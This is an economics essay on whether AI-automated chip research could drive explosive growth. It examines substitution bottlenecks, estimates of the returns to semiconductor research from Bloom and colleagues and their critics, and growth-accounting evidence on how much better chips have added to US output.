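Bottlenecks limit both what better chips add to economic output and how much AI can speed up chip research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. How much AI speeds up the laboratory's progress depends on the share of research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The strength of the bottlenecks corresponds to the elasticity of substitution, and his central case is equivalent to a θ of 0.5.

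That value has some evidence behind it. In an earlier study, Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated the elasticity for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that it was typically near 0.5. They compared teams of people, though, and did not observe machines replacing them. Benjamin Jones also suggests informally checking whether progress exploded when some important research task became vastly easier. Computers can do regression calculations in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

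In one of his examples, machines account for a third of research spending. If they became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only 1.5 for the same share and elasticity. His figure is higher because the laboratory can move the money it saves on machines into the remaining tasks. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, while telescopes, buildings and laboratory equipment do the rest, infinite AI productivity would make progress only 1.44 times as fast.

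Having AI take over more tasks has a much larger effect. With infinitely productive machines, progress is 4 times as fast if AI also takes over a quarter of what human researchers now do, and 225 times as fast if it takes over 90 percent. Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration. At a θ of 0.5, this requires AI to take over at least about half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. If it takes over 60 percent, machines must also be about 100 times as productive as now, but if it takes over 80 percent, about 10 times is enough. Jones concludes that extreme intelligence on a minority of research tasks adds little, and that a field in which most tasks are cognitive could gain far more than one that relies on experiments.

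Chip research contains both kinds of work, so his formula can be applied to it. Palma and colleagues estimate that design takes half of the industry's research spending. Suppose AI did all chip design for free and the elasticity of substitution between design and the rest of chip research was 0.5. Research would progress twice as fast if companies kept the savings, and four times as fast if they moved the savings into process technology and equipment.

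These are one-time gains, so the feedback loop dies out, but they could still be large. With returns of 5, a permanent fourfold increase in effective research would eventually put chips about a thousand times ahead of their old trend. If returns really are that high, bottlenecks rule out an explosion more easily than they rule out a large improvement in chips. That improvement would then face bottlenecks in the wider economy, which Benjamin Jones calls a double bottleneck.

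He also argues that AI could matter a great deal even if it falls far short of transformative. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year and stayed there, living standards would be about 50 times higher after 150 years, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

### How fast AI must take over the remaining tasks

Davidson and colleagues answer the weak-links argument in section 6 of their paper. Their result can survive a θ below 1 if the share of tasks that people still do shrinks fast enough. Its rate of decline must be at least

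(1 − θ) × growth of AI labor relative to human labor

The condition follows from the formula for effective labor. With θ below 1, growth in AI labor shrinks the AI term relative to the human one. Automation works the other way, because it reduces the share 1 − f that multiplies the human term and lets people concentrate on fewer tasks. Dividing the human term by the AI term gives

((1 − f) / f)^(1/θ) × (AI / people)^((1−θ)/θ)

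If the ratio of the human term to the AI term grows without limit, the human term will determine the total. Once AI does most tasks, the share f that it does hardly changes, so the ratio's growth rate is the growth rate of 1 − f divided by θ, plus (1 − θ)/θ times the growth rate of AI labor relative to human labor. For this to be zero or less, 1 − f must shrink at least (1 − θ) times as fast as AI labor grows relative to human labor. At a θ of 1 the required rate is zero, which is why Davidson and colleagues' main calculation uses a fixed share of automated tasks.

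The requirement is demanding in practice. At the starting growth rates that Davidson and colleagues assume for software and chips, AI labor grows 147 percent a year even without more chips. If the number of people is constant and θ is 0.5, the share of tasks left to people must shrink at a continuous rate of about 74 percent a year, halving every 11 months. A share that starts at 80 percent must fall to 2 percent after five years. The measured pace was 1.7 percent a year in US private business and 4.2 percent in the computer industry. At a θ of 0.9, the required rate falls to 15 percent a year, still several times the computer industry's pace.

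When AI labor grows more slowly, automation doesn't have to proceed as fast. If software did not improve and only chip quality grew, at 35 percent a year, the human share of tasks would have to halve every four years at a θ of 0.5. But in an explosion the growth of AI labor keeps rising, so the required pace of automation rises too, and people must have no tasks left by the time the model reaches infinity.

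Growth continues even if the condition is not met. When AI labor is abundant but automation is too slow to keep up, effective labor grows at the rate of human labor plus 1/(1 − θ) times the rate at which the human share declines. If that share declines 1.7 percent a year and θ is 0.3, automation adds about 2.4 percent a year, close to the growth in labor productivity that Jones and Tonetti measure for private business since 1950. If chip research matched the computer industry's 4.2 percent a year, with a θ of 0.5, effective research would grow 8.4 percent a year without any new researchers. At returns of 5, that would sustain steady progress slightly faster than the historical pace of Moore's law, but not explosive growth.

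A task that AI can never do eventually breaks the condition, because the human share of the work cannot fall below that task's share. If the task makes up 1 percent of the work, the human share stops declining at 1 percent once everything else is automated. Effective labor can then grow only as fast as the number of people doing that task, even as AI labor keeps growing.

The ceiling may still be very high. If all the researchers move to the final 1 percent of tasks and AI does the rest without limit, effective labor is 10,000 times what the same people could do alone at a θ of 0.5, and about 700 times at a θ of 0.3. This assumes that people can retrain for whatever work is left and that so many of them can work on it at once without getting in each other's way. The gain is far smaller when nobody can move. With 5 percent of tasks left to people and a θ of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula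 gives a 3.6-fold gain, compared with 72-fold if all workers could move. An unautomatable task therefore rules out infinite growth, but growth could be very fast for a long time before reaching the ceiling.

### Whether more output at one stage reaches the end product

Software offers a recent test, because AI has made one stage of the work much faster while people still do much of the rest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines the activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with records of which AI tools they used. It matches these developers with similar ones and compares their work before and after they adopted each tool. Commits, or saved changes to a project, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative increase reached 140 percent with coding agents that work alongside a developer and 180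 percent with agents that work on their own.

The gains from AI shrank at later stages of software production. According to MIT Sloan, developers using AI started 50 percent more projects and made 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that users can install. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four marketplaces but no increase in total usage. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap for the latest tools, with 741 percent more lines of code but 20 percent more releases.

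A gap like this does not by itself prove that the elasticity is low. If θ were 1 and coding made up a quarter of the work behind a release, a 180 percent increase in coding would also raise releases by about 30 percent. With a low elasticity, further increases in coding would add less and less, which a single pair of numbers cannot show. Demirer and colleagues provide stronger evidence by estimating the elasticity between AI and human effort at 0.25, lower than the values Jones and Tonetti or Benjamin Jones use in their main calculations. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in releases to human bottlenecks in the production chain.

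The result suggests that bottlenecks matter even in fields that need little laboratory equipment. Benjamin Jones names software design as a field where almost all tasks are cognitive and very capable AI could speed up progress enormously, yet human work still limits the number of releases. In chip design, too, coding is followed by verification, and a mistake in a finished chip costs much more than one in an app. Verification could therefore hold back faster chip design even more than it holds back software. With a θ of 0.25 in chip research, and the growth in AI labor assumed above, the human share of tasks would have to halve every seven or eight months for the loop to explode.

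The study covers the first few years of these tools, when companies had barely changed how they review and release code. An elasticity measured over so short a period probably understates how far people can eventually rearrange their work. If AI also takes over reviewing, testing and release decisions, the share of automated tasks rises, and the gain could be large even at the same low elasticity.

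Research that produces finished products may still fail to speed up the economy. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a policy research organization, describes work by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues on more than four decades of data from US companies. They found that companies still get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before and still turn ideas into growth at a fairly stable rate. Trends common to all companies pulled growth down. EIG suggests slower spread of ideas between firms, slower growth in the labor supply and regulation as possible causes, although Fort and colleagues did not test these explanations. If that is right, adding AI researchers would not remove the obstacle. But the same findings conflict with the claim by Bloom and colleagues that ideas are getting harder to find, on which the estimated returns to research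 depend.

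## How large are the returns to semiconductor research?

Davidson and colleagues take their estimate of r = 5 for chips from a single study, in which Bloom and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant rate. To show that a fixed number cannot, Bloom and colleagues only had to find that research effort had risen a great deal while progress had not sped up. A growth forecast, however, depends on the exact ratio between the growth rates of research effort and the technology. The evidence that chips have become harder to improve is therefore much stronger than the evidence that r is 5 rather than 3 or 7.

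### Building the estimate

To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues started with the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip manufacturing equipment from around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung, they used the share of each company's patents that covered semiconductors to estimate how much of its research went into chips. They then divided this spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to get the number of effective researchers.

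Because transistor counts follow nearly a straight line on a logarithmic chart, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes growth of 35 percent in every year instead of measuring each year's progress. If progress is constant, research productivity has to fall exactly as fast as research effort rises. The estimate of r is therefore just 35 divided by 6.8, the yearly percentage growth in effort behind the 18-fold rise, or about 5.1.

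This assumes a parallelization penalty, λ, of 1. With a λ of 0.75, which Bloom and colleagues also tried, β falls from 0.2 to about 0.15, but r, the ratio of the two growth rates, stays the same.

The choice of wage matters more. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by graduates' pay partly because less talented researchers usually earn less and so add less to measured effort. But college attendance has risen since 1971, so the average graduate may now be less able, and the pay of equally able people may have grown faster than average graduate pay. Effort would then have grown by less than 6.8 percent a year, and r would be higher. If effort had grown by 5.8 percent a year, r would be 6. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations using GDP per person instead of graduates' pay and got similar results.

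### Why chips rank above other fields

Bloom and colleagues found that ideas are getting harder to find. Chips are their leading example, but have almost the lowest β in their paper. They put β above 3 for the whole economy. For crop yields, counting only research on seeds, it ranges from 2.5 for cotton to 7.2 for corn. For listed companies, it is between 0.9 and 1.8, depending on whether they measure a company's progress by its sales, market value, employment or sales per worker.

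The gap in research returns between chips and crops comes almost entirely from output growth. Research effort on corn seeds grew 7.8 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, slightly faster than research effort on chips, but crop yields grew only about 1.5 percent a year while transistor counts grew 35 percent a year. Both fields needed more and more researchers to sustain growth. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was rising so fast that companies found it worthwhile to keep adding researchers even as each one achieved less.

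One β in their results is lower than the one for chips. When they include research on protecting crops from pests and weeds, the β for cotton is −0.9, because cotton yields grew faster while research effort barely rose. Taken literally, this means that a fixed team of cotton researchers would make yields grow faster and faster forever. That is implausible, and it shows how misleading a ratio of two growth rates can be when the data are noisy, though the record for chips is longer and much steadier.

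Rankings between fields also depend on the units used to measure progress. Doubling the number of transistors in a given area requires each feature to be only about 30 percent narrower, so chip progress measured by feature width is half as fast as progress measured by transistor count. Using feature width, the same research would give an r of 2.6.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues make a related criticism in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Bloom and colleagues analyzed crop yields in percentages, although the yields grew by a roughly fixed amount each year. Measured that way, even a constant number of researchers producing constant gains would give a β of 1. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues instead counted years of life saved. The low β for chips therefore doesn't prove that chip research is easier or more rewarding than crop research.

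In the growth model, r should refer to percentage growth in the computing that a given amount of money buys, because AI labor rises in proportion to the calculations that chips perform, and people pay for chips out of output. Transistor count is a proxy for this measure.

### Which research to count

Bloom and colleagues tested their conclusion with several other measures of research spending. Their narrow measure counts each company's research only in proportion to the share of its patents that are in the semiconductor class, even for companies that mainly make chips. They also gave half weight to conglomerates and to newer firms that make memory chips or chips for cars and televisions, reasoning that some of this work has little to do with Moore's law.

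In a January 2017 draft of their paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort had risen 78-fold, but they had left out the chip research of many large companies, including IBM and Toshiba. Adding the missing conglomerates cut the estimated increase to 18-fold, the figure in the published paper.

The last three columns of the table give r and automation thresholds for these alternatives. Bloom and colleagues did not calculate these values, which come from dividing 35 by the growth of effort and putting the result into Davidson and colleagues' explosion condition, with the condition's other values unchanged.

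| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r | Threshold if AI works only in chip research | Threshold if AI does the same share in every sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8 percent | 7.3 | 14 percent | 10 percent |
| Narrow, some firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6 percent | 6.3 | 16 percent | 11 percent |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8 percent | 5.1 | 19 percent | 13 percent |
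| Broad, some firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6 percent | 4.6 | 22 percent | 14 percent |
| Baseline of the January 2017 draft | 78-fold | 10.1 percent | 3.5 | 29 percent | 17 percent |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6 percent | 2.6 | 39 percent | 20 percent |

Bloom and colleagues call the narrow measure their most conservative because it shows the smallest fall in research productivity. However, it is the least conservative choice for a growth forecast because it gives the highest r and the lowest thresholds.

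The Intel figure is a poor guide to the industry. Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4 percent of the research that Bloom and colleagues counted for that year. Most of the 347-fold increase comes from Intel's growth from a start-up into the industry's largest research spender. Engineers at other companies were already improving chips, and the starting total should include their work.

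Choosing between the narrow measure and the baseline is harder. The narrow measure leaves out most of Intel's research spending today, because semiconductor patents fell from 75 percent of the company's total in 1970 to 8 percent by 2010. The patent class it uses covers semiconductor devices and how to make them, while inventions in processor design usually fall under computing. Transistor counts depend mainly on process technology, so the narrow measure may match them better. But its r of 7.3 would then apply to process technology and provide little evidence about the returns to chip design.

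The 2017 draft shows how much the estimate for the starting year matters. Intel's research in 1971 was 2.7 percent of the industry total in the draft and 0.4 percent after the revision. If the figure for Intel didn't change, the revision raised the 1971 total six- or sevenfold and the 2014 total by little more than half. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that undercounting early research would distort their result. If the true total for 1971 were twice their revised figure, effort would have grown 5.1 percent a year and r would be 6.9. If they had instead missed half of the research in 2014, effort would have grown 8.3 percent a year and r would be 4.2.

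Nintil, a science and technology blog, reran the calculation with Bloom and colleagues' data and questioned their choice of companies. Intel dominates the spending, and several others on the list, such as Broadcom, may never have made a chip that appears on the Moore's law chart. Nintil suggested that part of the decline in research productivity might be specific to Intel. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's research budget grew 6.7-fold, while its rival AMD's grew 2.4-fold. But between 2016 and 2020, AMD's processors became about six times as fast on a standard test of a single task, while Intel's became 1.5 times as fast. However, AMD's budget leaves out the cost of developing the manufacturing process because TSMC makes its chips.

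Nintil then counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, to isolate the work of fitting more transistors on a chip. Their spending grew 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, which is an 8.1-fold rise in effective researchers. Nintil concluded that Bloom and colleagues' result stands, because their narrow measure also rose 8-fold. But that rise took 43 years, compared with 20 for these companies. The companies' research effort grew 10.5 percent a year, which implies an r of 3.3 and a threshold of 30 percent for chip research alone.

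That figure is probably too low, for the same reason as the one for Intel. TSMC grew by taking over manufacturing that other companies had done themselves, so part of the increase in its research replaced theirs. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho note that narrow input measures often have this problem, growing much faster than broad ones because they start from a smaller base. Published industry-wide measures give an r between 4.6 and 7.3, and no plausible recount would lower it to the 1 that Davidson and colleagues use for software. With transistor growth of 35 percent a year, an r of 1 would require research effort to have grown more than 3 million-fold since 1971.

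### Whether transistor counts measure the right output

The output measure is less certain because a chip can have more transistors by being larger and more expensive. Doubling both the transistor count and the price leaves transistors per dollar unchanged. If the price of a typical leading chip had risen 5 percent a year faster than other prices, computing per dollar would have grown about 30 percent a year instead of 35, and r would be 4.4.

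Counting transistors can also understate progress. AI chips get more calculations from each transistor than general-purpose processors do, partly by using less precise arithmetic. The baseline measure of effort includes the salaries of the designers who achieved those gains, but the transistor count doesn't include the gains.

The next table gives r for several assumed doubling times of computing per dollar. The columns use research effort growth from the narrow measure, the baseline and the 2017 draft.

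| Doubling time of computing per dollar | Effort grows 4.8 percent a year | Effort grows 6.8 percent a year | Effort grows 10.1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 9.6 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| 2 years | 7.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 3 years | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 years | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Using a three-year doubling time instead of a two-year one lowers r by about a third, as much as using the 2017 draft instead of the baseline. If r were 1.7, the lowest value in the table, AI would have to do about 58 percent of chip research before progress in that sector became explosive by itself.

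In the published paper, Bloom and colleagues also replace transistor counts with the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity from 1975 to 2011. Total factor productivity accounts for the industry's machines and labor and the prices of its products. Measuring it properly requires quality-adjusted prices, which track what a chip of the same capability costs from year to year. Research productivity still falls on this measure, by 3.2 to 6.1 percent a year depending on which research they count. For r to be about 5, the industry's total factor productivity would have had to grow roughly five times as fast as research productivity fell, or 16 to 31 percent a year. Slower growth would mean a lower r, even though research productivity would still be falling.

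### A possible slowdown

Bloom and colleagues mention a debate about whether Moore's law is slowing, and cite work by the economists Kenneth Flamm and Unni Pillai on the industry's shift from faster chips toward chips that use less power. They keep the 35 percent figure because a slowdown would strengthen their conclusion. Nintil makes the same argument and adds that transistor counts are the most favorable measure, since other measures of chip performance are still rising, but more slowly than before.

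For a growth forecast, a slowdown has the opposite effect, because it lowers r. It also lowers r by more than a simple ratio suggests. If progress is slowing, the growth of effort alone no longer gives the fall in research productivity, and the fall in the growth rate has to go in too. With λ at 1, the research equation gives

β = (growth of effort + rate at which progress is slowing) / growth of the technology

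Suppose transistor growth fell from 35 to 25 percent a year over ten years, while research effort kept growing 6.8 percent a year. The growth rate itself would shrink about 3.4 percent a year, and transistor growth would average about 30 percent. Then β is (6.8 + 3.4) / 30, or 0.34, and r is 2.9. Dividing 30 by 6.8, which ignores the slowdown, would give 4.4. A moderate slowdown could therefore cut r by about a third without any change in how research is counted.

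A slowdown could also be temporary, for example if engineers later get around the obstacle that caused it. An r estimated from a bad decade would then be too low, and one from an unusually good decade would be too high. The chip estimate has the advantage of a long record, which averages over several generations of technology. But that average may obscure a change in the most recent generation, which matters most for a forecast.

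### Estimates since 2014

The spending data that Bloom and colleagues use end in 2014, and Nintil's recalculation extends to 2015. Both stop before the boom in AI chips, and research effort may have grown faster since then. Palma and colleagues estimate that the cost of designing a chip for the newest process grew about 21 percent a year between 2006 and 2020. That is the cost per design, though, and fewer companies may have designed such chips as costs rose. If the industry's total effort had grown even 10 percent a year while computing still doubled every two years, r would be 3.5.

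Davidson and colleagues assume a value for r in their growth model and don't measure it. In the model, the number of chip researchers grows 7.4 percent a year, close to the 6.8 percent that Bloom and colleagues measured. But the 7.4 percent comes from dividing an assumed 37 percent growth in hardware by an assumed r of 5. With an r of 3, it would be 12.3 percent. The agreement with the historical rate is therefore not separate evidence that r is 5.

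The calculation is a reasonable way to fill in a number the simulation needs. But it assumes balanced growth, and a surge in spending on AI chips would make that assumption unsafe.

### Objections to the claim that chips got harder to improve

Other critics argue that Bloom and colleagues exaggerate how much harder research has become. Guzey and colleagues object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Two definitions fit the same history equally well. If each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose 64,000-fold. It rose under the second definition because chips gained over a million times more transistors per year at the end of the period than at the start.

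This complaint doesn't affect r, though it is a fair criticism of the word "ideas", and Bloom and colleagues concede that their title could have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. With a β of 0.2, the research equation already implies that each researcher adds many more transistors a year than before but raises the transistor count by a smaller percentage. Growth models depend on the percentage because each doubling of computing doubles AI labor, whether the chips began with a thousand transistors or a billion.

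Guzey and colleagues also show that a few assumptions are enough to overturn the 18-fold figure. Counting only research related to semiconductors, the narrow measure, cuts the rise to 8-fold. If half of today's semiconductor research concerns products such as solar cells and sensors, which have nothing to do with Moore's law, the rise is 4-fold. If the average researcher also became a quarter as productive because the most talented people went into software, effort hasn't risen at all. If older and more bureaucratic companies also make it twice as hard to turn ideas into products, research has become easier.

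They don't believe this final result and call the exercise hypothetical. The last two steps are also guesses about people and companies, with little evidence from the chip industry. Bloom and colleagues' adjustment for pay partly addresses the point about talent, if chip companies pay less able researchers less. Erdil and colleagues think this kind of adjustment may be incomplete, because an additional researcher can be less productive than the average one even after correcting for wages.

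These objections strengthen the forecasts of explosive growth, because if Bloom and colleagues exaggerate how much harder research has become, automating chip research should have a larger effect than Davidson and colleagues expect. A 4-fold rise in effort is growth of 3.2 percent a year, which gives an r of about 11 and a threshold of 9 percent for chip research alone. If effort hadn't risen at all, β would be zero, and in Davidson and colleagues' model any automation of chip research would eventually make progress explosive.

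Fort and colleagues' study of US companies, described in the magazine Asterisk, raises a similar issue by counting patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. The average company produced about 50 percent more patents per research dollar than in 1977, but the data vary too much to be sure of an increase. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, tripled per research dollar. The stock market value of the average patent fell, which Asterisk takes as a sign that companies are inventing as well as ever but profiting less from it.

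That criticism applies more to crop yields and company sales than to chips. Yields may not rise if farmers don't buy a better seed, but a transistor count describes a chip that engineers have already built. The two findings can also both be true. If companies get the same number of patents per dollar and spend more each year, patents grow exponentially while transistor counts grow at the same 35 percent a year. Each patent then contributes a smaller percentage gain, which is what Bloom and colleagues mean by falling research productivity. Fort and colleagues' data cover companies in general, so they do not include a separate value of r for chips.

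In *Eroom's law strikes again*, published on Soft Machines, physicist Richard Jones uses Bloom and colleagues' dataset to plot research spending by Intel and the wider industry. He amends their analysis on one point and finds that this strengthens their overall argument. If research productivity fell faster than Bloom and colleagues estimated, r is below 5.

Bloom and colleagues' general reply to criticism of their data is that the gap is too large for measurement error to explain. Research effort in the fields they studied doubles every 10 to 15 years, so for research productivity to stay constant, the true growth rate of progress would have to double that often too, and no sector shows anything like that. This is a convincing defense of their conclusion but not of the value of r, because a steady error in the growth rate changes r by the same proportion. If the true growth rate had been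 25 percent throughout, research productivity would still have fallen 18-fold, but r would be 3.7.

### What two trend lines can establish

Erdil and colleagues say that dividing one growth rate by another gives "rough estimates". They recommend statistical models that use year-by-year changes in both research and results. When they used this approach for the chess program Stockfish, they found that the simple ratio was about three times too high. Nobody can apply these models to the chip estimate as it stands, because Bloom and colleagues replaced the yearly changes in transistor counts with a constant 35 percent. The estimate has no standard error for the same reason.

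Using the ratio also means assuming that research caused the progress. Erdil and colleagues suggest testing this by checking whether a measure of research effort predicts progress better than a model in which effort has no effect (λ = 0). They find that effort measures often fail this test. The test can't be run for chips because the growth rate is constant. Few people doubt that research improves chips, but we cannot tell from steady trends in transistor counts and spending how much more progress an extra dollar would have bought.

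Causation may also run the other way, because chip companies have long treated the doubling of transistor counts as a target and may have spent whatever it took to meet it. This fits the research equation, since a harder technology needs more researchers to keep the same pace. But companies could also have raised their budgets because sales were growing, and spent part of the money on research that added little to transistor counts. The ratio would then understate what well-directed research can achieve.

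Research outside the chip industry is another difficulty. Bloom and colleagues point out that ideas borrowed from fields such as materials science raise chip companies' measured research productivity. Borrowing can therefore hide a decline in productivity but not create one, unless the flow of outside ideas has weakened over time. Borrowed ideas do matter for r, however. In a forecast where AI automates only chip research, outside research keeps growing at its old pace, so the chip industry gets less from its own extra effort than the historical ratio suggests.

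As a rough estimate of this effect, suppose outside research contributes a third of the progress that research effort produces, and that it grew 4.3 percent a year, the average for the whole US economy since the 1930s. Combined effort would then have grown about 6 percent a year, and β would be 0.17. The returns to all this research would be 5.9, higher than the usual estimate, but the returns to the chip industry's own two thirds would be only 3.9. The threshold for automating chip research alone would rise from about 20 to 26 percent.

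A better estimate would need periods when research spending changed for reasons unrelated to chip progress. Budget cuts in a recession or a sudden increase in government funding might qualify. If progress slowed or sped up a few years later, economists could estimate λ and β separately, as Erdil and colleagues did with Stockfish. They would have to account for research at one company that helps another, and for long delays, since work on extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades to reach factories.

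## How much have better chips added to economic growth?

Forecasters can use the returns to chip research to estimate how much chips will improve, but they need another number to estimate how much better chips will add to output. Economists have measured this for the past with growth accounting, which divides a country's growth among its causes. In US data, productivity gains in the chip industry added about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth between 1960 and 2007. Businesses' use of computers and other equipment that better chips had made cheaper added several times as much. These effects are large for an industry that produced 0.4 percent of national output, but small compared with the growth that Davidson and colleagues simulate.

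### How growth accounting credits an industry

Growth accounting starts with the growth of output per hour of work. Economists subtract the part that comes from workers having more equipment, known as capital deepening, and the part that comes from a more skilled workforce. The remainder is growth in total factor productivity, which many of these studies call multifactor productivity or innovation. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, use a version that, without its short-run corrections, reads

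growth of output per hour = sum over types of capital (income share × growth of that capital per hour) + labor's income share × growth of workforce quality + growth of total factor productivity

Chips affect two terms in this equation. A better way of making chips raises total factor productivity, and cheaper chips lead businesses to buy more computers, which raises the capital term.

Economists calculate the productivity part by multiplying an industry's productivity growth by its Domar weight, which is the industry's total sales divided by the output of the whole economy. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and its chip makers sell $1 billion of chips, after buying $0.6 billion of materials and services from other industries. Their Domar weight is 1 percent. If their productivity grows 10 percent, the same people, machines and materials produce another $0.1 billion of chips,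 which adds 0.1 percentage points to the economy's growth. The weight uses sales, not the $0.4 billion of value that chip makers add, because the improvement also lets them make more chips from the materials and services they buy. Other industries benefit through cheaper chips.

Suppose income from computers is 3 percent of national income, and lower prices lead businesses to increase computing equipment per hour of work by 20 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives another 0.6 percentage points of annual growth from using computers, six times the contribution from making the chips.

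Growth accounting assumes that each kind of equipment earns exactly what it adds to output. If a computer is worth more to a retailer than the retailer pays for it, the excess appears as higher productivity in retail, and nothing in the accounts links it to chips. The method can therefore miss some of the benefit of chips, and it can't measure how much.

### The 30.3 percent figure

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, often cites a more impressive number. *The U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (Parpala 2014), written during a fellowship at the association, reports that chips accounted for 30.3 percent of US growth due to innovation from 1960 to 2007. The number comes from a 2011 journal article by the Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson with Mun Ho and Jon Samuels. A draft from the year before, *New Data on U.S. Productivity Growth by Industry* (Jorgenson,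 Ho and Samuels 2010), contains nearly the same calculation for 70 industries. The table shows some of these industries.

| Industry, 1960–2007 | Domar weight | Productivity growth, percent a year | Contribution, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 0.076 | 1.94 | 0.150 |
| Retail trade | 0.083 | 1.38 | 0.114 |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 0.010 | 8.86 | 0.099 |
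| Computers | 0.008 | 10.77 | 0.086 |
| Farms | 0.042 | 1.40 | 0.050 |
| Construction | 0.093 | −0.79 | −0.070 |
| All industries | 1.814 | | 0.332 |

The weights add up to more than 1 because one industry's sales include goods that other industries use up. Dividing 0.099 by 0.332 gives about 30 percent.

"Innovation" here means only total factor productivity, which accounted for less than 12 percent of US growth in this period. Capital accounted for 60 percent and labor for 28 percent. Growth averaged 3.45 percent a year, and the chip industry's productivity gains account for about 3 percent of that growth. Parpala also quotes a later estimate, for 1948 to 2010, in which innovation accounted for 23 percent of growth. Multiplying that 23 percent by the chip industry's share of innovation gives 7 percent, more than twice the figure from Jorgenson and colleagues' own data.

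The total of 0.332 also subtracts the losses of industries whose measured productivity fell, which makes every successful industry's share look bigger. The top four industries in the table account for 135 percent of the total. Industries with rising productivity contributed about 0.85 points together, and chips account for 12 percent of that.

The chip industry was still important, since it contributed almost as much as retail with an eighth of the Domar weight. But the 30.3 percent figure leaves out everything that businesses gained by investing in computers, so it does not measure how much of US growth would have disappeared without better chips.

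### The productivity revival of 1995 to 2004

US output per hour grew 1.6 percent a year before 1995, 3.2 percent from 1995 to 2004 and 1.7 percent afterwards, according to slides by Sichel. The 1995–2004 revival is the closest thing in the record to a test of how faster chip progress affects an economy. Chip makers shortened their product cycle from three years to two in 1995 as competition intensified, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*. If each generation doubled the number of transistors, progress went from 23 to 35 percent a year. The estimated returns of 5 are based on a constant 35 percent, which would hide this change. After the shift to a two-year cycle, chip prices fell faster, computer prices followed, and businesses bought far more computers.

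Jorgenson and colleagues estimate that US growth was 1.10 points a year higher in 1995–2000 than in 1960–1995. Investment in information technology (IT) contributed 0.61 points to the increase, and total factor productivity contributed 0.62. Together these exceed 1.10 because businesses invested less in other equipment. Industries that produce IT, including chips, supplied about 60 percent of productivity growth during the boom. Oliner and colleagues also conclude that IT was a key driver of the revival. Their result holds after correcting for how intensively firms used their equipment, the disruption of installing it, and investment in intangible assets, which official statistics mostly leave out.

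The years after 2000 fit the chip explanation less well. IT investment collapsed, yet productivity growth rose further. Oliner and colleagues attribute most of the gain to faster productivity growth outside the IT-producing industries. They find that an industry's IT equipment was linked to changes in its productivity in the 1990s but not after 2000, which makes it less likely that the later gain came from companies taking years to reorganize around the computers they had bought in the 1990s. The industries whose profits had fallen most also tended to make the largest productivity gains, which suggests cost cutting.

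The effect had faded by 2004. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) estimate in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* that making and using IT together added 0.64 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour between 2004 and 2012. That was more than a third of that growth, but far less than IT had added during the 1995–2004 revival and a little less than in 1974–1995.

Part of the decline came from chip and computer production moving abroad. The share of US business output that came from making chips, computers and communications equipment fell by more than 70 percent from its peak in 2000. When a factory in Taiwan becomes more productive, the improvement doesn't count toward measured US productivity, although American businesses still gain from cheaper equipment.

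Byrne and colleagues also suspect that official statistics understated how fast processor prices were falling. Correcting this error would mostly shift productivity gains from computer makers to chip makers, because computer makers were using more chip capability in each machine than the statistics show. Total US productivity would rise only to the extent that the chips were exported. The chip industry's 30 percent share therefore depends on a price index that economists still dispute, while the estimate of the combined contribution of chips and computers is more reliable.

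The late 1990s suggest that speeding up chip progress by half might add as much as a percentage point a year to growth for a few years. Even that is probably too high. Jorgenson and colleagues call the investment boom an unsustainable bubble, so businesses would probably have bought fewer computers if they had judged the computers' value correctly.

### What a year of chip progress is worth

In *Semiconductors after Moore's Law*, Thompson, Besiroglu and colleagues (2023) try to put a dollar value on chip improvements. They first use official productivity data and patents to estimate how much of each sector's productivity growth comes from semiconductor innovation. They then use data on desktop, phone and server processors to estimate what buyers pay for more speed, more transistors or lower power use. Together, the two estimates link chip improvements to productivity and GDP.

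They estimate that a year's innovations in chips and hardware design permanently raise US output by $20–40 billion a year, and by another $8–16 billion as people put the improvements to other uses. The total is 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the roughly $27 trillion US economy. That is at or somewhat above the 0.1 percentage points that Jorgenson and colleagues attribute to the chip industry using quite different methods.

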